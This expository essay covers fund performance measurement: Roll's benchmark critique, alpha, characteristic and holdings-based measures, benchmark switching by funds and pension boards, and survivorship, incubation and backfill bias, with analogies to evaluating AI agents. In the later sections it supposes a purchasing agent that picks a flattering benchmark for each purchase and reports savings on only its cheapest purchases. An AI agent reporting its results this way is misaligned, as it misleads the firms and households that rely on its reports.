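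Roll's argument starts from the fact that a portfolio's beta depends on the index used to calculate it. Call an index *efficient* if no other mix of the available investments has a higher expected return for the same risk. It follows algebraically that, against an efficient index, every fixed portfolio's expected return is exactly what its beta predicts, so every alpha is zero. If judges do find lasting differences in alpha between fixed portfolios, their index must be inefficient. But there are countless inefficient indices, and they can rank the same portfolios differently, so the choice of index can determine which portfolio comes out ahead.

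For example, suppose a market has two stocks, X and Y, with expected returns of 9% and 6%. The stocks are equally volatile, their returns are uncorrelated, and the risk-free rate is 3%. One manager always holds X and the other always holds Y.

| Index | Beta of X | Beta of Y | Alpha of X | Alpha of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half X, half Y | 1.0 | 1.0 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Two-thirds X, one-third Y (efficient) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
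| Three-quarters X, one-quarter Y | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | +0.9 |

The manager who holds X wins under the first index, ties under the second and loses under the third, without doing anything differently. The first and third indices have a correlation of 0.89, so someone looking at a chart of their returns would be unlikely to see that they reverse the result. Roll (1977), in *Critique of asset pricing theory tests*, warned that plausible indices tend to be highly correlated, which makes the choice between them seem unimportant when it isn't. A manager who may choose the index has an obvious opportunity to exploit this.

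Neither manager in this example knows anything the judges don't. A skilled manager does, and she could earn a positive alpha even against an efficient index by moving into X shortly before it rises. Jensen had argued that skill at predicting the market would, if anything, exaggerate alpha, provided the manager varied the fund's risk around a steady target. But Dybvig and Ross showed in *Differential Information and Performance Measurement Using a Security Market Line* that a manager with superior information can appear either above or below the security market line to an observer without that information. They found only limited exceptions, such as when her information concerns individual securities.

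Alpha can still be used for a narrower question, whether someone who already holds the index would gain by moving a little money into the fund. X's positive alpha indicates that a holder of the half-and-half index would gain from a little more X. But a higher alpha doesn't mean a better portfolio. Dybvig and Ross (1985), in *The Analytics of Performance Measurement Using a Security Market Line*, proved that against an inefficient index, with a risk-free asset available, efficient portfolios always have positive alphas, but very inefficient portfolios can have them too. In the two-stock market, the efficient mix has an alpha of +0.5 against the half-and-half index, while X alone, a worse portfolio, has +1.5.

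The algebra is specific to investments, but rankings of AI agents can reverse in a similar way. Suppose one support agent resolves 85% of easy tickets and 30% of hard ones, while another resolves 75% and 45%. The second wins by 2.5 percentage points on an even mix, but the first wins by 5 when 80% of the tickets are easy. For a firm choosing between them, the natural mix is that of its own tickets. A developer advertising an agent to thousands of firms has no such mix, and can pick the test suite that favors its agent.

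### Better baselines for funds

In *A reply to Mayers and Rice (1979)*, Roll maintained that nobody had removed the ambiguity of choosing an index, but accepted that other methods of evaluating performance had some advantages. Researchers have since developed several such methods. Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley describe benchmarks based on an index that follows the fund's style, on the fund's exposure to several "factors", and on the characteristics of the shares it holds.

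A factor model extends Jensen's formula. The best-known one, by Fama and French, adds two terms to the market's return: the amount by which small companies outperform large ones, and the amount by which shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounting value outperform expensive ones. A manager who simply buys small, cheap companies gets no credit for the extra return that such companies earn as a group. But somebody still has to choose the factors. Cheng, Yan and Yan, in *De facto time-varying indices-based benchmarks for mutual fund returns*, found that popular share indices have significant alphas when measured against such factors. An index that follows a published rule has no manager whose skill could explain this, so the alpha must come from the model or from chance.

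Daniel, Grinblatt, Titman and Wermers took a different approach and looked at what each fund owned. Their paper, *Measuring Mutual Fund Performance with Characteristic-Based Benchmarks* (1997), sorts shares by company size, by price relative to accounting value, and by return over the previous year. With five groups for each characteristic, there are 125 combinations and so 125 passive portfolios, and every share a fund holds has a match among them. The fund's score for picking shares is the sum, over everything it holds, of

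weight of the share in the fund × (return of the share − return of its matching portfolio)

If a small, cheap company's shares return 14% and the matching portfolio returns 12%, the manager gets credit for only 2 percentage points, multiplied by the share's weight in the fund. In data on more than 2,500 funds from 1975 to 1994, Daniel and colleagues found some ability to pick shares, particularly among aggressive growth funds, but no ability to predict which *kinds* of share would do well. This can be reconciled with Jensen's gloomy results because calculations from holdings leave out fees and trading costs, so a manager may pick shares well and still charge investors more than the picks are worth.

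Grinblatt and Titman went further in 1993 and dispensed with an outside benchmark altogether, which, as Cheng and colleagues note, was a way around Roll's criticism. Their measure compares a fund with its own past:

(current weight of the share − earlier weight) × return of the share in the next period

The manager's score is the sum, over all shares, of the change in each share's weight in the fund multiplied by its later return. If a manager moves 10% of a fund from one share to another, and the new one then returns 6% while the old one returns 2%, the manager scores 0.4 percentage points. Changes made without useful information should average out to zero. However, a manager who moves steadily into riskier shares can get a positive score without skill, because riskier shares return more on average. A manager who found an excellent share ten years ago and has held it ever since scores zero,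 because the measure only counts changes in holdings.

These ideas suit AI agents rather well because an agent's log can serve the same purpose as holdings data. Cheng and colleagues point out that holdings data arrive much less often than return data, but a firm can record every ticket its agent handles. It could match each ticket to others with the same product, customer type and length, and count only the difference between the agent's result and the average for those tickets. The firm should record these characteristics before the agent starts work and not let the agent supply them.

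The comparison with past behaviour also applies here, with the same weakness. If a purchasing agent used to split its orders evenly between two suppliers and now sends 80% to one of them, the firm can check whether that supplier was cheaper after the change. But this check shows only whether the change was wise, so an agent that has overpaid the same supplier from the beginning would score zero.

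### How long skill takes to show

Even a perfect baseline for each year or task doesn't remove luck. Analysts often summarise a manager's record by the *information ratio*, which is the average amount by which the manager beats the benchmark in a year, divided by the standard deviation of that amount. A manager who beats the right benchmark by 2 points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, has an information ratio of 0.5. If the years are independent, the expected t-statistic, which measures how far the record stands out from luck, is

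t = information ratio × √(number of years)

By convention, a t-statistic of about 2 counts as reasonable evidence of skill. This manager's expected t-statistic reaches 2 after 16 years (√years = 4), but at that point she has only about an even chance of having passed the threshold. For an 80% chance, she needs about 32 years. With an information ratio of 0.25, the expected t-statistic takes 64 years to reach 2.

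Jensen had between 10 and 20 years of data on each fund, so his tests could easily have missed some skilled managers. Even the aerospace fund's −8.1% a year wasn't statistically significant, because the fund had only 13 years of very erratic returns. Skill hasn't been much easier to find in more recent data. Cheng and colleagues simulated how widely alphas would vary by chance, and found that luck could explain the positive alphas of US share funds but not the negative ones. Costs may explain some of this difference, since a fund pays them every year regardless of luck.

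AI agents seem to have a large advantage here, because they can do thousands of short tasks in the time a fund takes to produce one annual return. The support agent, for example, fell 2.6 points short of the staff on its own mix of tickets. If the firm already knows the staff's success rates precisely, a gap of that size reaches an expected t-statistic of 2 after about 1,100 tickets, which a busy help desk might handle in a week.

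That calculation treats every ticket as a separate piece of evidence, which is often wrong. An agent that misunderstands the refund policy will probably mishandle every refund request for the same reason. If tickets come in groups that concern the same underlying problem, a standard correction is

effective number of tickets = actual number / [1 + (tickets per problem − 1) × correlation]

where the correlation is between the outcomes of two tickets about the same problem. With 20 tickets per problem and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,100 tickets carry about as much information as 105 independent ones, and the firm needs roughly 11,500 to get the precision it thought it had.

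Collecting more tickets from the same week doesn't help judge how an agent handles events that didn't happen that week. A thousand routine requests are weak evidence of how an agent will cope with a product recall, just as a thousand daily returns from a rising market are weak evidence of how a fund will do in a crash. Funds have long records partly because investors want to see how they perform in different conditions.

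Model updates limit how long a firm can spend collecting data. A firm with 1,000 tickets a week would take nearly three months to collect 11,500, and by then the developer may have replaced the model, leaving the firm with a good estimate for an agent it can no longer use. The firm could pool the tickets from before and after the update, but only by assuming that the update made little difference, which is one of the things it needs to find out. Investors have the same problem when a fund with a long record hires a new manager.

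Short, varied tasks make AI agents much easier to judge than fund managers, provided the firm counts distinct problems instead of tickets. Long tasks don't have that advantage, because an agent that completes four large software projects between updates produces only four results. A firm relying on those alone would know less about the agent than Jensen knew about most of the funds he studied.

### Credit within a team of agents

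When several AI agents work together, a firm may know what the team contributed and still not know which agents to keep. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, measure an agent's importance by changing something about it and seeing what happens to the team's score. They average the effect over different combinations of teammates that have or haven't undergone the same change:

effect of changing agent A = sum over groups S of weight of S × (score with S and A changed − score with only S changed)

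Anyone using this formula has to choose what change to make, how to weight the groups and which score to use. Each choice can affect which agent looks most important.

The simplest weighting, *leave-one-out*, changes one agent and keeps the rest of the team the same. The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, averages the agent's effect over all possible groups. Suppose either of two agents can do a job alone with 60% success, and both together do no better. Removing one makes no difference, so leave-one-out gives each a contribution of zero, while the Shapley value gives each 30 points. Now suppose neither can do the job alone, but together they succeed 60% of the time. Leave-one-out gives each 60 points, which adds up to twice what the team achieved, while the Shapley value again gives each 30.

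A firm can tell from leave-one-out scores, but not from Shapley values, that it should drop one agent in the first case and keep both in the second. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing a fixed payment between the two agents' developers, because the shares add up to the total. However, computing it exactly requires evaluating every possible group of agents, and the number of groups grows from 32 for a team of five to more than a million for a team of twenty.

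Lu and colleagues tested these methods on teams of four to six agents doing office work, web research, programming, and planning in a simulated Minecraft world. The two weightings usually produced similar rankings, with average correlations between 0.66 and 0.82 depending on the change made. They agreed much less on the office tasks, where two agents had the same role and removing one made little difference. Leave-one-out used between a twelfth and half as much computation as methods that try many groups.

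The type of change made to an agent mattered more. Removing an agent tests what would happen without it, while giving its role to another model tests what would happen with a different agent. In planning teams with a coordinator, removal concentrated the measured importance in a few agents, because such a team can hardly function without its coordinator. Replacing the underlying model spread the importance much more evenly. The coordinator role can therefore be indispensable even when the model filling it is easy to replace. A developer who asked for a large share of the revenue because the team collapses without its agent would be confusing the importance of the role with that of the model.

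An agent that is important to keep isn't necessarily the best one to improve. When Lu and colleagues chose which agent's instructions to rewrite by measuring the effect of removing agents, the team of agents succeeded on 44.2% of tasks. When they measured the effect of rewriting the instructions instead, the team succeeded on 48.0% with leave-one-out and 49.1% with the Shapley value. They chose the agents on one set of tasks and measured success on another, so the improvement isn't just a result of fitting the choice to the test.

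Using a different score nearly reversed the ranking of agents in an AI team for medical consultations. Giving the "Specialist" a different model slightly lowered the team's diagnostic accuracy but raised its score on medical ethics questions by 6 points. Giving the "Safety Reviewer" a different model lowered accuracy by 1 point and the ethics score by 8. A hospital that looked only at diagnostic accuracy would have had little reason to change the Specialist's model and might have missed the improvement on ethics questions.

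All of this requires running the team again with the change in place. Evaluators can instead ask an AI model to read the record and estimate how the team would have done without a given agent. On the planning tasks, this used about a fifth as much text as removing the agents, but the estimates disagreed with what happened in 30% to 52% of cases. Most of the errors were predictions that the smaller team would succeed when it failed. Using a more capable model didn't reliably help. GPT-5.4 overestimated the smaller teams' success more than the cheaper GPT-5-mini did. For teams with a coordinator, every model's estimates were less accurate than assigning the same average score to every group.

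## How fund managers choose and change their benchmarks

Roll showed that two plausible indices can rank the same managers differently, so it matters who picks the index. For American mutual funds, the fund company picks it. Since 1993 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required funds to compare their returns with those of at least one "appropriate" broad market index, and until 2022 it left the choice almost entirely to them. Funds leave a better record of their chosen benchmarks than most other agents do, because the comparison appears in the public prospectus and researchers can check years later how well the index suited the fund.

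Fund companies can name an index that doesn't match what the fund holds, switch from one index to another, and apply the new index to returns the fund earned before the switch. For example, a fund that holds small-company stocks might name the S&P 500, an index of large companies. If it later switches to a small-company index, its investors are better informed. Restating the past ten years against the new index can be honest too, if that index was the better match all along. But the company knows how the restated record will look before it decides, and it can keep the old index if the new one would make the fund look worse.

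### An index that doesn't fit

Almost a third of actively managed, diversified US share funds named a benchmark index that didn't match their style (Sensoy, 2009, *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry*). A fund's style is the size of the companies it buys and whether it buys cheap "value" shares or more expensive "growth" shares. Investors still moved money into funds that had beaten the index they named, even after Sensoy allowed for measures that captured the funds' style better.

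Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley (2019), in *Benchmark Discrepancies and Mutual Fund Performance Evaluation*, looked for mismatches in what the funds owned, using a measure called active share:

active share = ½ × sum over all shares of |weight in the fund − weight in the index|

For example, take a fund with 60% in company A and 40% in company B, and an index with 50% in A, 20% in B and 30% in C. The fund's active share against that index is 30%, which is half the sum of the differences in weight (10 + 20 + 30). The fund's best match is the index that gives it the lowest active share. Cremers and colleagues then measured the active share between this best match and the index in the prospectus, and counted a *benchmark discrepancy* only if it was above 60%. A fund whose prospectus names an index very similar to its best match therefore isn't counted as having a discrepancy.

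Swedroe (2022), in *How funds change benchmarks to flatter their performance*, summarises the published results, which cover 1,745 funds from 1991 to 2015. Another index fitted better than the one named in the prospectus 65% of the time, and the two differed enough to count as a discrepancy in 37% of those cases, or about a quarter of the total. Funds with a discrepancy beat their prospectus index by 0.17 percentage points a year and trailed the best-fitting index by 1.26. In the 2019 draft, these figures were 0.66 and 0.84. The gap in returns between the two indices hardly changed (1.50 points in the draft, 1.46 in the published version), so it is more dependable than the finding that these funds beat their own index.

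Most of that gap in returns is a reward for risk. The best match was usually riskier than the named index, and differences in exposure to known sources of risk explained about 89% of the gap. These funds resemble the fund with a beta of 1.5 that "beat the market" by 3 points but had an alpha of zero.

Even an index of the right style can be too easy to beat. The Russell 2000 and the S&P SmallCap 600 both track small American companies, but Swedroe reports that from 1994 to 2021 the Russell returned 9.5% a year and the S&P index 11.1%. The Russell did worse partly because traders buy and sell ahead of changes in its membership. A manager who held the shares in the S&P index could have claimed to beat the Russell 2000 by 1.6 percentage points a year before costs.

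Identifying which particular funds have a bad benchmark is harder. Sensoy's method compares a fund's usual style category with that of its index, then checks which index its returns follow more closely. In Cremers and colleagues' sample, this method flagged 23% of funds and their own flagged 26%. But only about 22% of the funds flagged by at least one method were flagged by both, so an outsider who accused a fund based on one method would often find that the other did not flag it. Funds that failed only Sensoy's test gained no significant advantage from the index they had named.

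Managers' motives are even harder to establish, because some probably name the S&P 500 out of habit. Mateus, Mateus and Todorovic (2019), in *Benchmark-adjusted performance of US equity mutual funds*, studied 1,281 funds that named it and found that 64% belonged to categories it didn't suit. In 61.2% of cases, the funds' alphas were higher against the S&P 500 than against a more suitable index. One might expect 50% if managers chose without regard to their alphas, but a much higher figure if they always picked the easier index. Nearly 30% of the funds in the bottom quarter of the rankings moved up when ranked against the more suitable index, so their managers had named a benchmark that made them look worse.

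Whatever the motive, a flattering index attracts money. Cremers and colleagues estimate that an index that overstates a fund's performance by 1 point brings in as much money as a real improvement of 0.54 points. Investors therefore disregard roughly half of the exaggeration, and they disregard more of it when the fund's chosen index is further from the one that best matches the fund.

Data on flows can't fully separate the effect of the comparison from other effects, such as that of advertising, so Eulenberg and Frey (2025) ran an experiment in *On the Role of Benchmarks for Retail Investors*. They showed 500 people three years of returns for US mutual funds, sometimes beside an index of international shares that was no guide to the manager's skill. When the index had done worse than the fund, participants invested about 22 more units out of 1,000 than when they saw no index. The effect is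 small, but Eulenberg and Frey had excluded 446 people who failed checks of attention or understanding, and those people might have been easier to sway. An index that had done better than the fund didn't reduce investment. It even made participants more optimistic about the fund, which Eulenberg and Frey hadn't predicted and can't fully explain.

Skilled managers may need an easy index less. Cremers and colleagues found that, among funds whose holdings differed greatly from their benchmark, those without a discrepancy had an average alpha of 1.28% a year, compared with 0.07% for those with one. An investor could reasonably treat a well-matched benchmark as modest evidence in a manager's favour.

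### How a switch rewrites a ten-year record

For *Moving the Goalposts*, Mullally and Rossi (2025) collected funds' benchmarks by hand from prospectuses filed between 2006 and 2018. Of 2,870 funds, 1,050 changed their benchmark at least once. The SEC let these funds compare their past returns with the new index and required them to show the old one for only a year after the change (Mullally and Rossi, *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*, CLS Blue Sky Blog). The indices that funds added had lower past returns than the ones they already used, by an average of 0.83 percentage points over one year, 2.39 over five years and 4.81 over ten.

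A gap of that size can determine whether a fund beats its benchmark. Suppose a fund returned 100% over ten years, while its index returned 103% and another plausible index returned 98.2%.

| What the company does | Ten-year return of the index it shows | Fund's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old index | 103.0% | −3.0 |
| Switches, but judges past years by the old index | 103.0% | −3.0 |
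| Switches, and judges all ten years by the new index | 98.2% | +1.8 |

Switching to a new index doesn't by itself change the fund's past record. A year later, the ten-year comparison would combine nine years of the old index with one of the new, and the company couldn't have known in advance which index would do worse that year. It avoids this risk by applying the new index to past years as well. The fund's average yearly return then goes from 0.16 points behind its index to 0.10 points ahead. A typical switch can put a fund that was slightly behind its index ahead of it, but a fund that was 20 points behind over the decade would still be well behind.

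Companies have honest reasons to change an index. In ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Loophole Lets Funds Mislead Investors on Performance* (2022), Robby Greengold, a strategist at the fund-rating firm Morningstar, said that a fund may have changed its strategy, or the company may want to pay the index provider a lower licence fee. He also said that Morningstar didn't often come across such changes. Mullally and Rossi found them in 6.85% of fund-years, or about one fund in fifteen each year. An analyst could think changes at that rate are rare, but they are enough to affect over a third of funds in thirteen years.

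Cheaper licences wouldn't explain why the new indices had done worse in the past. A change of strategy might, if managers tend to move into unpopular kinds of shares after a bad run, because the right index for the new strategy would then have low past returns too. But the added indices had returned 5.56 points less over five years than the index that best matched the fund's actual strategy. They also did worse in the years over which funds compared themselves with them than in the years before or after. A company that wanted an easy target for the future would look for an index with low returns in general. Low returns in just the years shown only make the past record look better, so this timing is the most persuasive evidence that companies chose indices with that record in mind.

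The funds most likely to switch benchmarks charged high fees, were sold through brokers and had performed poorly, and their investors were withdrawing money. Funds that switched took in $70 million more over the next five years than funds that didn't, or about 10% of the fund's size, and kept underperforming their peers. After the first year, new investors couldn't tell from the prospectus that the index had changed.

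Bond funds seem to behave similarly. According to *Credit Where It's Not Due*, active bond funds beat their chosen indices by 3% over three years, but the choice of index explained all of this lead. The funds lagged indices that tracked their returns more closely. They changed benchmarks infrequently, usually after a poor run and to an index that was easier to beat. The extra inflows that followed were temporary, so some bond investors may eventually have noticed.

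### Buyout funds and pension boards

People who buy a fund through a broker might be unusually easy to mislead. Pension funds' benchmarks have similar problems, even though these funds have professional staff and paid advisers who ought to protect them.

Buyout funds purchase whole companies with pension money and a lot of borrowing. *Performance of Buyout Funds Revisited* (Phalippou, 2014) compared the average buyout fund with several indices. The average fund beat the S&P 500, by 5.7 percentage points a year according to *How High is the Bar* (Carlo, Eichholtz and colleagues, 2025). It did about as well as indices of small companies, and 3.1 percentage points a year worse than an index of small, cheap companies bought partly with borrowed money.

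Phalippou has good reason to compare buyout funds with small, cheap companies, since those are what the funds mostly buy. Adding debt to the benchmark makes sense too, because a pension fund could borrow to buy ordinary shares, but the result depends on how much debt is added. CEM Benchmarking (2020), a firm that compares the performance of large investors, used small listed companies as its benchmark, with a delay of a few months to allow for slow valuations, and found that the average private equity portfolio had trailed them by 0.67%. In *Apples and Oranges* (2026), Phalippou finds that American private equity has performed broadly in line with public markets on data to the end of 2024. He argues that there is little dispute about the funds' returns, and that people reach different conclusions because they choose different benchmarks and filter the data differently.

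A pension board's own staff and consultants may also give it a flattering comparison. In Advisor Perspectives' *Lies Damn Lies and Performance Benchmarks* (2022), the investment consultant Richard Ennis argues that staff and consultants want to justify complex, costly portfolios for which they "themselves are the benchmarkers". The trustees then face two layers of agents, because the people they hired to check on fund managers also have reasons to report success.

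Augustin, Binfarè and Fermand tested part of this argument on data from 210 American public pension plans from 2001 to 2021. Institutional Investor reports that plans were 8% more likely to change a private equity benchmark in the two years after they changed their general consultant. Over the period, the benchmarks became easier to beat, and consultants who changed them were more likely to win further contracts. State law or their own policy requires many plans to search for a consultant at fixed intervals, so a new consultant often arrives for reasons unrelated to private equity performance. This makes it more likely that the consultant caused the benchmark change.

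This doesn't prove that the consultant meant to make the benchmark easier to beat. A new adviser might simply prefer another index, and clients might renew contracts with consultants who take the trouble to revise old benchmarks. Plans also tend to change benchmarks after recessions, when returns are recovering, and both the plans' reported returns and the benchmarks rose in the year of a change. The consequences can be serious whatever the motive. A plan is likely to put more money into private equity if it beats its benchmark year after year, so an easy benchmark can affect where retirement savings go as well as how the results look.

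Some changes also reflect a change in what the board wants to know. About two-thirds of the plans compared private equity with a stock index, often with a target around 3% above it, and about a quarter used an index of other private equity funds (a peer index). NCPERS's *Rethinking How Large Investors Benchmark Private Markets*, from an association of American public pension plans, points out that a stock index helps to test whether private assets have earned extra for being hard to sell, but doesn't give a board enough information about how well it picked managers. These two questions are much like whether to delegate and whom to hire. A board can answer both by showing both indexes, but if it replaces the stock index with a peer index, it can no longer see whether it should have invested in private equity at all.

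### Evidence that benchmarks improve

Other evidence on letting agents change their benchmarks is much more favourable. Chen, Evans and Sun (2025), in *Self-Declared benchmarks and fund manager intent*, found that funds with mismatched benchmarks held 45% of fund assets in 2008 and 27% in 2020. Most of the decline came from existing specialised funds that changed their benchmark to match their style. These were the kind of switches that Mullally and Rossi counted, but they made the named index more accurate.

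Chen and colleagues credit several market forces: investors learned to recognise poor comparisons, institutional investors put pressure on managers, and funds competed for customers who wanted a particular kind of investment. For example, a fund that specialises in small growth companies may get some benefit from beating the S&P 500 in a good year, but it will have trouble attracting a pension fund that wants a small-growth manager and compares all the candidates with the same small-growth index. The fund can compete for that client by correcting its benchmark.

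Alpha Architect's *Self-Declared Benchmarks and Fund Manager Intent* gives more detail from a working version of the paper, which covered 3,706 funds and 662 benchmark changes. The share of funds with a mismatch fell from 34.2% to 27.2%, a much smaller drop than in the share of assets. Larger funds must therefore have corrected their benchmarks more often, or lost assets if they didn't. Chen and colleagues also found that mismatches were less associated with biased performance at funds whose strategy is hard to put in one category. A fund with broad holdings may have no index that fits, so naming an imperfect one isn't necessarily deceptive.

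These results are compatible with Mullally and Rossi's, even though the two periods largely overlap. A small-company fund that replaces the S&P 500 with a small-company index has corrected its style. If it chooses the Russell 2000 because that index has done worse than the S&P SmallCap 600, it has also made its own past performance look better. Not all the additions were corrections. In an earlier draft of Mullally and Rossi's paper, which Swedroe summarises, 454 of 766 added benchmarks were not of the style that best reflected the fund's strategy. Chen and colleagues provide good evidence that the named indices now fit better, but the decline in mismatches doesn't show that companies have stopped considering past returns when they choose among the indices that fit.

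After twelve years of learning and competition, funds with mismatched benchmarks still held more than a quarter of the assets, even though the industry had free data, professional raters and dozens of suitable indices.

Carlo and colleagues provide the main evidence that frequent switching can be innocent. They studied 1,128 pension plans around the world between 1991 and 2018, focusing on benchmarks for "real" assets such as property, infrastructure, farmland and commodities. Of the plans that held such assets, 42% changed at least one of these benchmarks. A portfolio's returns, whether over the previous year or longer periods, didn't predict a change. If plans were switching to hide poor results, changes should have been more likely after poor returns.

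Plans changed benchmarks more often in newer markets, such as infrastructure and natural resources, than in privately held property, which has had established indices for decades. In the early years, many plans had to compare infrastructure with a mix of ordinary shares and bonds, and they switched to specialised indices when index firms began to offer them. The changes had no systematic link to the pay of the plans' chief investment officers, who might have earned larger bonuses by beating an easier target.

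In the year a plan changed its benchmark, the benchmark's return and the plan's own return both fell by about 1.2 points, so the plan's reported lead stayed about the same. The plan may have moved into different investments and updated its benchmark to match, or its own return may have been going to fall anyway, in which case keeping the old benchmark might have exposed a shortfall. Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that changes "may also serve to offset the appearance of underperformance". They also didn't compare each new benchmark's past returns with those of the one it replaced, the comparison in which Mullally and Rossi found their effect. Their study is therefore good evidence that pension plans don't usually switch because they have done badly, but weaker evidence that plans, once they have decided to switch, ignore which candidate makes them look best.

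### When choosing one's own benchmark does harm

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between investors. Mullally and Rossi found the most switching among funds sold through brokers, and Chen and colleagues give institutional investors some of the credit for corrections. In *Peer Versus Pure Benchmarks in the Compensation of Mutual Fund Managers* (2025), 71% of managers had pay that depended on their performance against similar funds, and the firms that paid them this way served more sophisticated investors. However, Eulenberg and Frey cite work by Elton and colleagues on accounts for wealthy people and institutions, where managers also chose benchmarks that overstated their performance and clients responded by giving them more money. Expertise helps only if the expert checks the comparison and doesn't gain from a flattering result, and pension consultants may prefer an easy benchmark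 despite their expertise.

Like a broker's customer, a household that lets an assistant such as Dots do its shopping probably won't check which price the assistant compared the purchase with. A large company has buyers who could check, but a manager who brought in the agent and also reviews its savings reports is in much the same position as the pension consultant.

A good index matters at least as much. Anyone who doubts a US share fund's benchmark can redo the comparison with half a dozen others in minutes, and Chen and colleagues observed improvement in that market. In private equity, researchers who know the field well still disagree about which index to use. Most work that people give to AI agents is more like private equity. For example, nobody publishes a weekly index of what a competent buyer pays for office printers. Some products do have public price histories, which make it easier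 to judge an agent that buys them.

An opportunistic change of benchmark is hard to tell from an honest one in a new market, where managers change benchmarks often because better ones keep appearing, as happened with infrastructure. In a settled market, a change is unusual enough to deserve an explanation. AI agents resemble the new market. Developers replace models and test suites within months, so a company that reports its agent's performance against a new comparison each year will usually have a plausible reason.

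Users of AI agents also lack the public record that all the mutual fund studies relied on. Sensoy, Mullally and Rossi, and Chen and colleagues could study funds' choices because the SEC makes funds publish their benchmarks and returns. An agent's savings report usually goes to one customer. If agents switched comparisons as often as funds do, researchers couldn't easily collect the reports and find out, and raters and competitors couldn't pressure developers over a pattern they couldn't see.

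Switching benchmarks is also easier for an agent. A fund company has to revise its prospectus and show the old index for a year, while a purchasing agent writes a new report after every purchase and can choose a different benchmark each time. If the agent's price has an even chance of beating any one benchmark, and the benchmarks are independent, the agent will find a saving to report on 75% of purchases when it can choose between two benchmarks and on 97% when it can choose among five. Real benchmarks tend to move together, which lowers these figures, but the agent would still report savings on more than half of its purchases while saving nothing on average.

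## Counting only the successes

An agent that must use one fixed benchmark can still make its performance look better by choosing which results to compare with that benchmark. The purchasing agent did this when it reported a saving on only the four cheapest of its ten printers.

Researchers who study investment funds distinguish several forms of the problem. *Survivorship bias* arises when failures drop out of the record, as when a fund company closes its worst funds and averages the rest. *Backfilling* means adding past successes to the record later, as when a hedge fund joins a database after two good years and includes those years' returns, while a fund with two bad years never joins. *Incubation* means running many trials in private and publishing only some. *Best-of-many reporting* means making many attempts and reporting only the best result. Survivorship bias and backfilling mostly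 distort averages over many agents, while incubation and best-of-many reporting can make a single unskilled agent look highly skilled.

### How good luck can look

Suppose 1,000 agents have no skill, and each has an even chance of beating its benchmark in any year. On average, about 31 of them will win five years in a row (1,000 × (1/2)⁵). If an investor picked an agent in advance and it then won five years in a row, that would be fairly good evidence of skill, because luck produces such a record only about 3% of the time. But if she heard of the agent because of its record, the record is weaker evidence, because luck alone would produce about 31 like it.

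Luck also affects how large the best result looks. If unskilled results follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The right-hand column applies this to funds whose yearly lead over the benchmark has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

| Attempts | Average best result (standard deviations above the mean) | Apparent lead of an unskilled fund (points) |
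|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.0 |

A skilled manager who adds 2 points a year would look poor next to the best of 20 unskilled ones. The usual test for skill also fails, because a single unskilled record gets a t-statistic above 2 about 2.3% of the time, but the best of 20 independent ones does so 37% of the time. The first few attempts add the most distortion, so an agent that hides only four failures gets about half the benefit of one that hides 49.

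### Funds that disappear

Around 1990, several researchers found that successful funds tended to stay successful, which looked like evidence of skill. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) showed that the disappearance of failed funds could produce the same pattern.

Suppose that each year, 400 wild funds each have even odds of beating or trailing the market by 20 points, and 400 steady funds each have even odds of beating or trailing it by 2 points. No fund manager has any skill. Any fund that trails by 20 points closes and disappears from the database. After two years, the database contains all 400 steady funds but only the 100 wild funds that won twice. Of these 500 survivors, 300 won in the first year, and 200 of those won again, a repeat rate of 67%. The first-year losers are all steady funds, and only half of them won in the second year.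 If the deleted funds are included, both rates are 50%. Brown and colleagues gave numerical examples in which this effect was strong enough to explain the published evidence of persistence.

The bias in average returns is smaller. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, measured it by following every fund that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged into another, they used the terms of the merger to work out what its investors had received. Their estimates and earlier ones by Grinblatt and Titman range from 0.1% to 0.9% a year, according to Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*

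The size of the survivorship bias depends on the length of the record. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, found a bias of 0.07% a year in one-year samples and 1% in samples longer than 15 years. Fund companies seem to close funds after several bad years, so a short sample still includes most of the funds that will fail. A longer record makes it easier to tell skill from luck, but it also increases the bias if the database deletes closed funds. A bias of 1% a year would nearly offset the average alpha of −1.1% that Jensen found, so it could make a typical group of losing funds look average.

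Most hedge fund databases have kept their dead funds since 1994. But in *Hidden Survivorship in Hedge Fund Returns*, Aggarwal and Jorion (2010) found that one of them, TASS, had absorbed another database and had probably taken in only the funds that were still alive. These funds made up about 60% of those added to TASS between April 1999 and November 2001, and the resulting bias averaged more than 5% a year.

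### Records that begin with a success

Fund companies often start several funds with their own money and later open some of them to the public. Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5% a year after adjusting for risk. Once they opened, they attracted more money, but their advantage disappeared. Evans described one case for *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden business school. A firm incubated about a dozen funds and heavily advertised one that had returned 30%. Investors put over $2 billion into it, but its returns after it opened to the public were mediocre.

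Subsidies, as well as luck, may explain the reversal. *Star Creation* points out that some companies subsidise funds during incubation and stop after selling them to the public. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that many of the funds companies released had done badly in incubation. These tended to have investment objectives that attract a lot of money whatever the fund's record. An investor therefore can't assume that an incubated fund's record makes it look better than it is, but she should still ignore that record because she doesn't know how the company chose which funds to release.

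Hedge funds have more freedom, since they report to databases voluntarily and mainly for marketing. Jorion and Schwarz (2017), in *The Fix is In*, cite an estimate by Malkiel and Saha that returns from before a fund joined a database were 7.3 points a year higher than returns from afterwards. The effect on a fund's whole record is

backfill bias = difference in yearly return × (backfilled period / whole period)

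so a fund with two backfilled years in a ten-year record looks about 1.5 points a year better than it should.

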